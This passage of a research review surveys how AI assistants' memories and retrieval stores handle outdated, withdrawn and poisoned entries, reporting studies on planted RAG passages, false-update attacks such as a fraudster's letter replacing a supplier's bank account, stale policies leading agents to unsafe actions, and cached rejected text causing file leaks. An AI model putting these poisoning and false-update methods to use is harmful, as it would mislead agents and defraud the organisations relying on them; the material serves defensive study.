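When most retrieved passages are planted, the attacker has most of the votes. Xiang and colleagues point out that once malicious passages outnumber useful ones, even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. But an attacker often doesn't need a majority. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), a single planted document succeeded in 20% to 43% of cases against a defence of this kind. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) also notes that each separate call still reads the attacker's raw text. Its own design first turns passages into structured claims.

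RobustRAG also lost accuracy when there was no attack, answering 58% of Wei and colleagues' questions correctly, compared with 74% for ordinary answering. Xiang and colleagues had found little or no loss in most of their tests, but they used ten search results per question and left out questions that require combining several passages.

ShieldRAG uses the separate answers only as leads. It searches again for evidence on each one, excludes the documents that produced them, and combines what it finds with the model's own knowledge. With no planted documents, it answered 80% of questions correctly. Removing the step that uses the model's knowledge raised attack success with five planted documents from 10% to 17%. Llama could answer 56% to 82% of the test questions without any documents, but this step would help a company's assistant less because public models have no knowledge of the company's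 refund rules.

Voting can also favour outdated information. If six old manuals contain the previous refund rule and one new memo replaces it, the old rule wins six to one, even when no one has attacked the system. The system would need to remove superseded documents before counting votes.

### Re-reading a source or repairing what was remembered

When a document changes, an assistant can either correct the facts it extracted earlier or discard them and read the document again. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, compared the full cost of each approach using public intensive-care records. After someone withdrew or replaced a document, an agent had to list the patient's medicines. The count of tokens included building the memory, revising it and every use. The table shows the average for 20 patients after a withdrawal:

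| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read all current documents | 1,827 | 2,018 |
| Keep extracted facts and redo only the changed document | 4,129 | 4,924 |
| Keep facts and summaries, and repair only the affected ones | 7,375 | 8,676 |
| Rebuild all facts and summaries | 9,717 | 11,607 |

During revision, repair used a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as rebuilding. But the records were so short that the extracted facts and summaries were longer than the originals.

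Let *F* be the extra tokens for building and revising the memory, *r* the tokens for each re-reading and *m* the tokens for each use of the memory. Memory becomes cheaper after

*F* / (*r* − *m*) uses

and never does if *m* is at least as large as *r*. In a test with 20 uses, that was the case in 11 of 12 combinations of model, record size and method. In the other, memory saved 12.6 tokens per use against a fixed cost of 8,213, so it would take about 652 uses to break even.

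Memory compared better with full re-reading when records were longer. When Chu added documents that the task didn't need, bringing each record to about 10,000 tokens, memory became cheaper than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Part of that saving came from extractions that hit their length limit and left information out. Re-reading only the permitted sources was cheapest at every length, and on the longest records it used about 5% of the tokens that full re-reading did. Prefix caching also lowers the cost of re-reading. With repeated input at a tenth of the normal price, full re-reading on Qwen stayed cheaper than all three memory methods over 20 uses.

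Re-reading was also better at picking up changes. When Chu replaced one medicine's strength in the records of 13 patients, both models gave the new value for all 13 after re-reading, but for only 8 or 9 after repairing or rebuilding memory. In every failure, the model left out the new value even though it was in the prompt. But the models omitted other medicines more often after re-reading, so they gave both the new value and a complete list for 9 or 10 patients, compared with 7 or 8 after repair. That difference was not statistically significant, nor were any of the four main tests in a follow-up.

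The experiment used two small models and put the whole memory into every prompt. A memory that retrieves only a few records would use fewer tokens each time, so the token ratios may not carry over to other systems. Comparing memory with reading only the relevant source should still be worthwhile before a company builds a system to repair memories.

### Whether a clean context removes old influence

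A clean context removes the influence of anything the system leaves out of it. The system can then correct the refund rule by re-reading finance's policy, provided finance has updated the document. Re-reading the fraudster's letter would only return the same false account number, so a fresh run needs a source independent of the suspect entry, such as the company's supplier registry.

The safety of a separate call also depends on what it returns. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with its policy checks turned off. Twenty-one attacks succeeded when the planner could open hidden text, and none did when it could only pass the text along unopened. A quarantined model's summary can likewise carry an attacker's instruction to the planner or to another agent. Limiting the output to fixed choices prevents this, but a schema with a field for an account number, such as Zha and Wang's, would still accept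 the fraudster's number.

Finally, the result may return to shared memory. If a clean sub-agent reads the letter and the main agent saves its findings as an ordinary note, the next session starts with the false account again. SPA keeps each result's original trust label for later tasks, much as Louck's design does. SPA reused a suitable earlier result 90% of the time when one existed. Over a series of related requests, however, its label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%. Letting later planners see stored values, with the label checks off, raised the attack success rate only from 0.3% to 0.6%, but Girrens and Wang caution that the attack they used barely tests delayed poisoning.

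### Which requests justify the cost

A fresh run is worthwhile if

*p* · *q* · *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the stored version is wrong, *q* the chance that a fresh run would correct it, *L* the loss from acting on the error and *c* the extra cost. With the one-hour time limit in the earlier refund example, 4.8% of cached answers were out of date. If a wrong refund costs $50 and a fresh run always finds the current rule, skipping the cache saves $2.40 per request on average, far more than the price of a short model call. A question about the canteen's opening hours probably doesn't justify the extra call.

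For the supplier's account, *q* is close to zero if the assistant re-reads the letter and close to one if it checks the registry. A first payment to a new account is a good candidate for a fresh run because the potential loss is large and the lookup is quick.

Processing each request afresh is poorly suited to long projects. An assistant that forgets last week's decisions may repeat rejected work or ask the user to explain everything again, and some preferences are recorded only in memory. Strict separation causes a similar problem within a single task. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that fixing the plan in advance suits software engineering badly, because an agent has to read test results and change its approach repeatedly. Restricted feedback from the quarantined model helps, but it has to compress what that model saw and may lose a detail the planner needs. For such work, the assistant can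 keep the project's history and re-read only the facts that a consequential action depends on, such as the account number just before a payment.

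## Marking outdated entries invalid, and enforcing the mark

When finance replaces the refund rule, the assistant can mark the old rule invalid that day and keep the rest of its memory. It doesn't have to wait for a time limit or re-read the policy before every refund. Unlike expiry, invalidation follows an event and affects only the entries that the event contradicts.

Soft revocation marks an entry invalid but keeps it. Deleting the rule would be simpler, but the assistant then couldn't explain to an auditor why it approved a $200 refund last year, and nobody could restore the rule if the withdrawal was a mistake. Soft revocation is the wrong choice for information that has to be erased, such as a salary figure a colleague wants removed. It also protects the company only if the mark stops later searches from returning the entry as current.

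### When a fact held and when the system knew it

A memory can give each fact a validity interval, the period during which the fact was true, so that it can answer questions about the past. A *bi-temporal* memory adds a second interval. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes *valid time*, when a fact held in the world, from *transaction time*, when the database stored or changed it. Updates and deletions in that store only close intervals, so every earlier version remains.

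Suppose the new refund rule takes effect on 1 January, but the assistant learns of it on 5 January:

| Entry | Valid time | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds under $500 need no approval | Until 31 December | Until 5 January |
| Every refund needs approval | From 1 January | From 5 January |

A $200 refund paid without approval on 3 January broke the rule, but the last column shows that the assistant could not have known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that two clocks distinguish a fact that was later replaced from one that was always false. The old refund rule was once valid, but the fraudster's bank account never belonged to the supplier, so that entry has no valid time, even though the assistant believed it for a few days.

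Intervals also allow an exact definition of contradiction. *TOKI* (2026) defines two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and property, different values, and overlapping validity intervals. The two refund rules contradict each other until someone closes the old one's interval. *TOKI*'s example is a patient whose medication is penicillin from March and amoxicillin from a later entry. But a patient can take two medicines, so a system using this definition also has to specify which properties allow only one value.

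### Four steps from a change to a safe action

Marking a record invalid removes its direct influence only if four things happen:

1. The system notices the change.
2. It records the mark on the old entry.
3. The application that uses the memory can see the mark.
4. Retrieval leaves out marked entries.

Shen and colleagues tested this chain on five memory systems. They gave each system a withdrawn record that permitted something harmful, along with its replacement, and asked an ordinary question. A model then received the results and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran ten trials for each combination of nine scenarios and nine models, for a total of 810 trials per system and condition.

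They loaded the records in two ways. With *direct insertion*, they wrote the old record as already invalid in each system's own format, which completed the first two steps. With *indirect insertion*, they supplied ordinary text describing the change, and the system had to determine what the change had replaced.

| System | Direct insertion | Indirect insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returns the old record | Marks it in 4 of 9 scenarios |
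| mem0 | Withholds it by default, returns it if the operator turns off a filter | Never marks it |
| langmem and cognee | Delete it | Never mark it |
| Zep | Not possible | Marks it in 6 of 9 scenarios, but hides the mark from applications |

With direct insertion, Graphiti and the version of mem0 without its filter returned the old record every time. Models then acted unsafely in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%), though this rate does not estimate how often memory systems fail in practice. The unsafe rate was zero for mem0 on the same data with its filter on, and 10% for Graphiti with indirect insertion. Zep's result is more worrying, because 364 of 810 trials (45%) were unsafe with ordinary text and unchanged settings.

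The models received only the text of each record, without dates or marks, and the old policy always came before the new one. Shen and colleagues suggest that withdrawn policies tend to use more absolute wording, which similarity search favours. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 15% of trials with Grok-4-Fast to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so current rates may differ.

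Models took the unsafe action in 13% of trials in the five scenarios where the system prompt forbade it, compared with 81% in the other four. But the two groups also differed in how obviously harmful the action was, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

### Why an old fact does harm next to the new one

Dates could help a model pick the newer of two conflicting statements. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* by numbering statements and telling the model that higher numbers replace lower ones. For each of 74 questions, they gave it the newest statement and three unrelated ones, then swapped one unrelated statement for the obsolete version.

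| Model | Correct with unrelated statements only | Correct with the obsolete statement present |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

In all 50 cases where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the obsolete value. But the "updates" were invented and often contradicted common knowledge, such as one that made Harare the capital of France. The models may have answered from their training rather than the memory, which would matter less for a company's refund rule that no public model has learned.

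*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team a player belongs to. A memory that selected what to keep and one that kept everything returned the same top result for every question, but when no dates were shown, their accuracy differed by 29.5 percentage points with one model and 65.6 with another. A test that checks only whether the right fact comes first would therefore miss errors caused by an old version further down the list.

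### Enforcing the mark at every read

Shen and colleagues compared several defences on the two configurations that returned marked records:

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Prompt telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter that checks the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Store-level filter that removes marked records before the model reads them | 0% |

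The prompt helped little because nothing in the text marked which fact had been superseded. The output filter did better, but the researchers had given it the withdrawn records, which a real system would not have.

The store-level filter checks *retrieval-time validity*, meaning whether a record is still current when the system reads it. The filter has to cover every read. In a further test on Graphiti, one agent carried out a task and another reviewed the same question using the same store. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer also chose it in 82% of runs, even though it saw nothing the first agent had written. Filtering both agents' reads reduced unsafe actions to zero.

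When agents had simulated tools such as a command line, they used a dangerous one in 17.2% of runs. A guardrail that refused dangerous commands did not change that rate. It rarely triggered because the old policy mostly led agents to actions that the guardrail's rules did not classify as dangerous. Filtering out entries marked invalid when agents read from memory cut the rate to 2.2%. Such a filter does not catch a plan or summary that an agent based on the old record and saved as a new entry.

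### A guard for stores that hide the mark

If a store doesn't show an application which entries are marked invalid, the application can't use the mark to filter them out. For such stores, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and the memory. It first removes any record that the store reports as invalid, then withholds the older record in each pair that seems to disagree about the same subject.

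To decide whether two records share a subject, the guard counts the content words they have in common and divides by the number in the shorter record. The result must be at least 0.45. To report a conflict, the guard also requires a sign of opposition, such as a pair of antonyms, different quantities, or a negation in only one record. "Refunds under $500 need no approval" contains all the content words of "Every refund needs approval", so the score is 1. Only the first has a negation, so the guard would correctly report a conflict.

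But the check would also report a conflict between "Refunds over $500 need a manager's approval" and "Refunds over $2,000 need a director's approval", although both rules can be in force. They share three of five content words, for a score of 0.6, and their amounts differ. In the tests with indirect insertion, the guard withheld 22 of 132 current facts, a false quarantine rate of about 17%. It withheld none with direct insertion.

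The guard also missed many outdated records. Zep split each policy into several facts and marked only some of them invalid, and the guard caught just 4 of the 14 marked facts that Zep returned. Unsafe actions on Zep fell only from 45% to 39%. The guard worked better on mem0 with indirect insertion, where it removed the few unsafe actions that remained under the store-level filter.

An earlier version of the guard raised unsafe actions from 0% to 100% on a store that exposed no dates or marks. When two undated records conflicted, it kept whichever came first in the search results, which are ordered by relevance, not age. The withdrawn policy usually ranked higher, so the guard kept it and hid the current one. The models had been choosing correctly when they saw both. The current version keeps both records and reports the conflict if it can't tell which is older.

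### Noticing a change that someone states

A filter can exclude outdated entries only if something has marked them invalid. Searching for an old entry that is very similar to the new one isn't enough to detect a replacement, because similarity doesn't distinguish a correction from a repetition. "The timeout is 1800 seconds" is more similar to "the timeout is 3600 seconds" than to many rewordings of itself. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) measured an average similarity of 0.81 between contradictory statements and 0.80 between restatements. The sample was small, with 22 contradictions and 32 restatements, but the scores of the two groups covered almost the same range.

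Yadav's memory system, MemStrata, uses a fixed rule instead. A model turns each new statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "session timeout", "is" and "3600 seconds". If an active entry has the same subject and relation but a different object, the software closes the old entry's validity interval. Searches then return only entries that are still valid.

In tests on four sets of made-up changes to software projects, a model that had to answer gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases with an ordinary similarity search and in at most 3% with MemStrata. Yadav also compared the rule with a memory that used one model to classify new facts and another to verify what it retrieved. When answering was optional, that memory gave old values in 25% to 57% of cases, and each retrieval took about 16 seconds instead of 2.

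This was not a fair test of whether a model can recognise outdated facts, because the verifier was told to check relevance and consistency with fixed rules, not which value was current. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) gives a better comparison. Having a model list the candidate values before a fixed rule chose the current one raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a comparison of the final choice alone, the fixed rule beat the model by only 2 points, so most of the gain came from separating the listing step from the choice. The benefit appeared only when the facts had explicit version information.

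MemStrata's rule also depends on the model extracting the same subject and relation each time. In free prose, the model did this for only about 44% of changes, and MemStrata's accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 74% for a search that used a model to reorder its results. MemStrata might well fail on the refund rules, because one covers refunds under $500 and the other covers every refund. If the model extracts those as different subjects, both rules stay active.

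Yadav's follow-up, *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026), drew on 707 real software fixes. Only 130 of them, or 18%, were changes to a single value that the extractor could match. On those, a model that had to answer gave the old value 36% of the time with ordinary search and almost never with MemStrata. The study also exposed a bug in MemStrata, which ignored capitalization and punctuation when it compared values, so it treated a change from "/API" to "/api" as a repetition and kept the old entry.

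If a memory is linked to its source, the system can also check the source for changes. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* describes a setting in which following that link once always reveals a newer record, so the agent misses the correction only if it doesn't use a lookup on that memory.

### Noticing a change that nobody states

People often mention a new situation without saying what it replaces. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *implicit conflict* and distinguishes two types. In a co-referential conflict, both statements concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one thing affects another, as when someone who cycles to work breaks a leg.

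Their benchmark has 400 such conflicts, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. They test each one with three questions. For the cyclist, these might be whether the user still cycles to work, a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day", and a request for a commuting plan that doesn't mention the bike or the injury.

| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
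|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same thing changed | 92% | 30% | 71% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, change had to propagate | 69% | 14% | 55% | (both types) |
| CUPMem, same thing changed | 91% | 78% | 32% | 68.0% |
| CUPMem, change had to propagate | 89% | 75% | 43% | (both types) |

Gemini was the best of the nine models that read the history directly. It usually recognised that a fact was out of date when asked, but tended to accept the same fact when the user took it for granted. Users often do this. For example, an employee might write "since small refunds don't need approval, please pay this one" after that rule has changed.

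The five existing memory systems, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini, scored between 5% and 18%. When LightMem, the best of them, stored new evidence, it retrieved the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases. But it failed to revise most of those old entries, because it classified only 3.3% of them as needing an update.

When new information arrives, CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, checks whether old memories are still valid. It searches for memories about the same part of the user's life, others that the change might affect, and a few more from the whole store. A model then decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. Later answers can rely only on active memories. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

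CUPMem was much weaker on ordinary requests, so withdrawing an old memory didn't always lead the assistant to use the new one. The benchmark also seems to overrate CUPMem, because every question concerns a fact that did change, so a system loses few points for discarding valid memories too readily.

TRACE, by Xiong and colleagues, guards against that mistake in two steps. A scanner proposes many pairs of statements that might conflict, and a verifier checks each pair against the original observations and their order. A shared topic isn't enough to invalidate an entry, so a later chat about train travel leaves an existing itinerary valid.

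### Who may withdraw an entry

A system that readily accepts updates also accepts false ones, and strict enforcement makes these more powerful by hiding the entries they replace. If a fraudster sends a letter claiming that the supplier's account number has changed, a rule like MemStrata's would close the genuine number's validity interval and leave the fraudster's number as the only valid one. A store-level filter would then hide the genuine number from the assistant.

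Motwani measured such attacks on a memory that kept the newest value whenever it merged entries on the same topic. With no defence, false updates succeeded in 6% of cases on Claude Haiku 5.5, 82% on Llama 4 Maverick, and between 20% and 42% on the other four models. Ranking the user's own statements above other sources stopped the attacks, except when the user approved a false value.

An attacker may also remove a true record without replacing it. When Motwani labelled entries by trust but still merged them, a user's statement that was merged with a planted note took on the note's low trust and expiry date. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the necessary detail was then missing for 12% of requests, compared with 2% when the software kept trusted and untrusted entries apart.

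The right to withdraw an entry should therefore depend on who wrote it. Li and colleagues assume that authority over a user comes only from that user's own statements, so one employee can't cancel another's preferences. By the same logic, only the finance department could withdraw its refund rule. Origin checks can enforce this, but they also delay genuine changes that arrive through untrusted channels.

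Another approach weighs the evidence and leaves close cases open. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, give each claim a score between 0 and 1:

score = (recency + strength of evidence + source's track record) / 3

If two scores differ by less than 0.05, the old entry stays active and the new one waits as a pending alternative. The table compares this with letting the newest claim win:

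| Test | Rule | Cases decided | Decisions that wrongly overrode a correct claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from web sources | Newest wins | 89% | 12.2% |
| | Weighted score | 21% | 3.9% |
| Synthetic shared memory | Newest wins | 97% | 23.3% |
| | Weighted score | 58% | 12.7% |

The weighted score made fewer mistakes but left many more cases undecided. Its default settings would also be risky for the supplier's account. The recency score halves every 24 hours, so a month-old database record scores almost 0 for recency, 0.9 for evidence and, with no track record, 0.5 for its source, an average of 0.47. A new, unsigned letter scores 1, 0.1 and 0.5, an average of 0.53, so the letter is chosen. With a half-life of 30 days, the database record would average 0.63 and be chosen instead. An attacker can get a high recency score just by submitting something new, so recency should count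 for little when the true value rarely changes.

Keeping both conflicting claims works well if better evidence arrives later. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases where two reports gave different locations for the same object and a later check settled the matter. A memory that recorded the dispute and then resolved it answered 97.9% of questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for one that simply kept all the reports. Graphiti scored 39.3% and kept both reports valid until the check in only 10.7% of cases.

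The system still has to decide whether to use a disputed entry in the meantime. If the assistant keeps using the entry, it may apply the old refund rule even after a genuine announcement. If it stops, anyone who can send it a letter about the supplier's account can hold up genuine payments.

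## Withdrawing what was derived from an invalid entry

The assistant may have used the old refund rule many times before finance's new one arrives. Suppose it has written a summary for new staff saying that small refunds go out the same day, planned next week's refunds on that basis, and already paid some. Hiding the old rule changes none of this, because the summary and the plan are separate entries and nothing marks them as invalid.

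To find such derived entries, a system needs *dependency links*, which connect each entry to the entries it came from. Following the links after a withdrawal is fairly easy, but recording them correctly is harder because a model that writes a summary doesn't reliably report which memories it used.

### Beliefs stored with their reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace dependency links back to the truth maintenance systems of early AI research. Jon Doyle's 1979 system stored a justification with each belief. When a justification failed, the program relabelled the beliefs that depended on it, unless they had another valid justification. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stored the sets of assumptions under which each belief held, so a program could track several possible situations at once.

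Suppose the assistant believes it may pay a certain $200 refund, both because the old rule allowed it and because a manager approved it. Doyle's method would keep that belief after the rule was withdrawn, since the approval still supports it. But his program drew its own conclusions from symbols, so it had the justification for each one. An AI assistant's memory is mostly prose, so someone or something has to link each conclusion to its justification.

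### Following links from a withdrawn record

PACMI, the system that Wang and colleagues built, gives every memory one of four states. An *active* record can support decisions now, and a *needs-verification* record depends on something that changed. A *historical-only* record mainly serves questions about the past, and newer evidence has replaced the value in a *superseded* record. In their example, an agent helping with a hotel booking learns that Hotel X is sold out on 10 January. With some wording filled in, the update works like this:

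| Stored record | How the change reaches it | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel X has rooms on 10 January | The new evidence replaces it | Superseded |
| Hotel X would suit the trip | The first record *supports* it | Needs verification |
| Book Hotel X | The claim above is *used by* this decision | Historical only |
| Hotel X has a good restaurant | No link | Active |

In PACMI, a language model decides which old records the new evidence directly replaces, and ordinary software then follows the links. If several paths lead to one record, that record gets the state furthest from active. Unlike Doyle's system, PACMI therefore flags a claim for verification even if another source still supports it.

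Similarity to the outdated record would be a poor way to choose which other records to withdraw. The restaurant record is still true, though its embedding may be close to that of the outdated record because both are about the same hotel. A note to send the confirmation to a colleague no longer makes sense once the booking is cancelled, even though it may share no words with the outdated record.

PACMI lowers the ranking of outdated records instead of removing them. For a question about the present, it adds 0.12 to an active record's retrieval score and subtracts 0.22 from a superseded record's. About a third of the entries it retrieved for such questions were still outdated or affected. A separate check therefore looks for outdated assumptions in the question and gives the model the current fact.

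On 300 questions about 100 invented cases, PACMI made 3 errors and the best of five rival methods made 29. Much of this advantage came from the premise check. When it was removed, errors on the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact rose from 3 to 50. Removing propagation along the links raised total errors from 3 to 11, an increase that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

Propagation had little room to improve results in this test. Each case had six old memories and one new piece of evidence, and the model received five of these seven records, nearly always including the new one, so it could often work out the consequences itself. Following a link was also never a mistake, because every record downstream of the outdated one was affected. Above all, the links came from the benchmark's annotations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system could extract them from ordinary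 text.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, found a larger effect in a test of agents that share a memory. When someone withdraws a record, their system follows its links and treats each kind of derived entry differently:

- It revokes beliefs.
- It quarantines summaries, profiles and shared copies until someone rebuilds them from the remaining sources.
- It logs reversible actions as needing to be undone, and irreversible ones as harm that has already escaped.

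Switching off this propagation lowered task success by about 11 percentage points on a set of 90 cases, and the drop was significant for both models tested. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, though, because a task counted as successful only if the system made all the required withdrawals.

MemTX can only repair what it has recorded. In one group of harder cases, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on the summary. All nine methods compared failed every one of these cases on all five models. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 copied the content without declaring its source, so the software had no link to check.

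Software could instead link each new entry to everything in the model's context at the time. That would miss far fewer derived entries, but it would also withdraw entries that didn't depend on the invalid one. With ten memories in context for every question, as in Bhowmik's test system, each new entry would get ten parents, most of them irrelevant. Withdrawing one common record could then put a large part of the memory in doubt.

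### Checking a plan's inputs before acting

Following links forward requires a store that records every entry derived from the withdrawn one. If several agents keep their own copies, there may be no such store. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) presents PlanFence, which follows links backward instead. Just before an action, it traces the plan back to its inputs and checks whether they are still current.

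Their example is a plan to ship an order, based on version 3 of the customer's requirements. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4, but nobody replaces the plan. A second agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirements and ships the order, because the latest plan is still the one based on version 3.

Each input has an owner, the one agent or service allowed to change it. PlanFence compares three versions of every input that the application has declared relevant:

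| Version the plan used | Version the agent holds | Owner's current version | What PlanFence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Allows the action |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Requests a new plan and checks again |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Fetches version 4, requests a new plan and checks again |
| Not recorded | 4 | 4 | Blocks the action |

It allows only one new plan and blocks the action if the second check also finds a mismatch. Refreshing the agent's memory can't hide an outdated plan, because the plan's own links still point to version 3.

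The problem arises without any special set-up. Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows with no checks. Only 3 of the agents that carried out the plans held an outdated requirement, but 15 held the new requirement and still took the wrong action from the old plan. The team defined the second measure after looking at the runs, so the exact rate means little.

They then tested an existing checker, S-Bus, which compares the versions an agent has read with the current ones. After one agent handed its plan to another, S-Bus detected none of 30 conflicts, because the second agent had never read the old requirement. When S-Bus was given the versions the planner had used, it detected all 30. PlanFence recovered those versions from the plan's links and detected 29; the remaining trial timed out during start-up.

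In 30 live workflows, five agents handled reservations, orders or software deployments, and the requirement changed once after planning. An agent that refreshed its memory only after choosing an action acted on the old plan every time. PlanFence completed all 30 tasks correctly, as did a version of the same check with a central store. In a further test, the acting agent refreshed its inputs before choosing and took the right action in 28 of 30 tasks. None of those tasks ended correctly, because a later agent still had the old requirement and reversed the action.

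In PlanFence's runs, the agent that audited the result also took 10 extra actions, compared with 4 for the central store. Each action was valid by itself, but making a valid payment twice still loses money, so the payment system would need its own protection against duplicates.

The delay depends on how often inputs change. On an emulated mobile network, PlanFence added 143 to 237 milliseconds per action at rates from one update per four actions to 16 updates per action. Announcing each update to all agents added 52 milliseconds at the lowest rate and 1,196 at the highest, and was as fast as PlanFence or faster when there was at most one update per action. With 128 shared items, PlanFence sent 8.1 KiB of data per action, compared with 81.7 KiB for checking every item. The saving disappeared when a plan depended on all the shared items.

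This assumes that the application records a plan's inputs faithfully. Chen and colleagues argue that this only requires logging, since the application already knows which records it gave the planner. Listing them all is safe but causes more replanning and blocking. If the application omits an input, PlanFence won't detect changes to that input.

Frequent changes can also stop work completely. With a two-second delay for replanning and two relevant updates a second, PlanFence blocked all 30 trials. A change can still happen between the last check and the action, as it did once in a live test. The check also only compares versions, so it can't detect a false record. A payment schedule based on the fraudster's account would pass as long as nobody had changed or withdrawn the account record, because all three versions would match.

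### Removing text from a prefix cache

In a prefix cache, nobody has to record dependencies, because the model's design fixes them. The state stored for each token depends on earlier tokens but not later ones. As *KVEraser* (2026) explains, deleting a passage therefore leaves the states before it valid but all the states after it contaminated.

If someone withdraws a 2,000-token document that comes after the first 20,000 tokens of a 100,000-token prompt, the system can keep the states for those 20,000 tokens but has to recompute the 78,000 that follow the document. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the ordinary price, the edited prompt costs the same as 80,000 ordinary tokens, compared with 9,800 if all of it were cached. If the document had come last, the system would have had nothing to recompute. Applications can therefore save money by putting text that may change near the end of the prompt.

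A cache like vLLM's handles such a deletion automatically, because the blocks after it no longer match. Session caches are dangerous when they stay in use after the application edits the conversation. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this on seven open models. The application had removed a rejected step from its transcript but kept the session's cache. In 25 of 63 cases, the removed text still caused the agent to send a sensitive file to the wrong recipient.

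Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced these errors but didn't stop them, since nothing in the cached states marks them as rejected. Rebuilding the session's cache from the current transcript stopped all the errors. In a smaller test, so did cutting the cache back to the point before the rejected step and restoring a copy saved at that point. Zhang and Yang estimate that restoring one session takes about 0.1 seconds on a server with 64 users, compared with 6.5 seconds for clearing and rebuilding everyone's cache.

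Cutting back works when the unwanted text is at the end. When a document is in the middle of a long prompt, some researchers try to avoid recomputing everything after it by refreshing only part of that text. In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026), the operator chooses what percentage of the later tokens to recompute. The system corrects the positions of the remaining text and recomputes the regions that seem to matter most for the next question. At 5%, it would recompute 3,900 of the 78,000 later tokens in the example.

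The result is approximate, because a refreshed token can still draw on states computed while the deleted text was present. The method aims only to restore the quality of the next answer. This may be acceptable after a correction to a travel plan, but it is a poor way to remove an attacker's instructions.

Choosing which tokens to recompute is also difficult. CacheBlend, an early method, picks those whose states in the model's first layers differ most from the cached ones (*KVFocus*, 2026). Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheWeave* that fixed rules of this kind did not consistently restore full accuracy, even on models trained for cache reuse. Their system learns which blocks to recompute. With 5% recomputed, its accuracy was on average 1.6% below that of full processing and 7.2 percentage points above CacheBlend's.

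Those tests involved documents that the system had processed separately and then combined, so the cached states lacked information about the other documents. After a deletion, the states instead retain information that should be gone. An average loss of 1.6% therefore does not establish that a withdrawn instruction has stopped working. The outcome may also depend on what the cache held before, in which case the same request could get different answers on different days. *Request Order Matters* (2026) investigates this problem in long-running agents. When text is deleted for security reasons, full recomputation is the only one of these methods certain to remove its influence.

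### Clearing a poisoned memory

After an attack, someone has to remove the planted entries without destroying the genuine ones. *MemSecBench* measured how well agents do this in 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. Once a malicious memory was in place, the researchers asked the agent in general terms to clean up its memory, without naming the bad entry.

On average, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of cases. They kept all the genuine memories that the case required in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Losing one of those memories was enough to fail a case, so these figures don't measure how much was lost. The usual test checks only whether the bad entry is gone, which makes clean-up look far more successful than it is.

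The agent program made a large difference. With the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same memory system, A-MEM, OpenClaw succeeded on both counts in 93% of cases and HERMES in 24%. An operator can't rely on a memory system's results without testing the system in the agent that will use it.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, avoid outright deletion. Their system, DREAM, gives each memory a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and ranks memories by *w* times their similarity to the question. Periodically, it adds a little random noise to each memory's embedding and calculates a stability score. Memories with unusually low scores become suspects. If a memory is a suspect or has not proved useful, its weight changes in each round to

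w · e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀(1 + k·s)(1 − c)

Here *s* measures suspicion and *c* measures how often the memory has contributed to successful tasks, both from 0 to 1. For a hospital-records agent, the team set λ₀ to 0.4 and k to 10. With these values, a fully suspect memory that has never contributed to a successful task keeps about 1% of its weight after one round. Memories that look stable and have proved useful move back towards full weight.

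When that agent used GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 2.1% and raised accuracy on harmless questions from 71% to 85%. On general-knowledge questions with a different retrieval model, DREAM held attack success to 2%, but its accuracy was 36.5%, compared with 50.5% for a simple text classifier that stopped attacks about equally well.

Liu and colleagues report that genuine memories kept nearly all their weight, but they don't count how many were lost. Their formulas suggest that some could be. The threshold for suspicion is 0.8 standard deviations below the average, and in a bell-shaped distribution about 21% of memories would fall below it even if none were poisoned. A genuine memory that the agent rarely needs, such as a rule for handling a product recall, can also fade because it has had few chances to prove useful.

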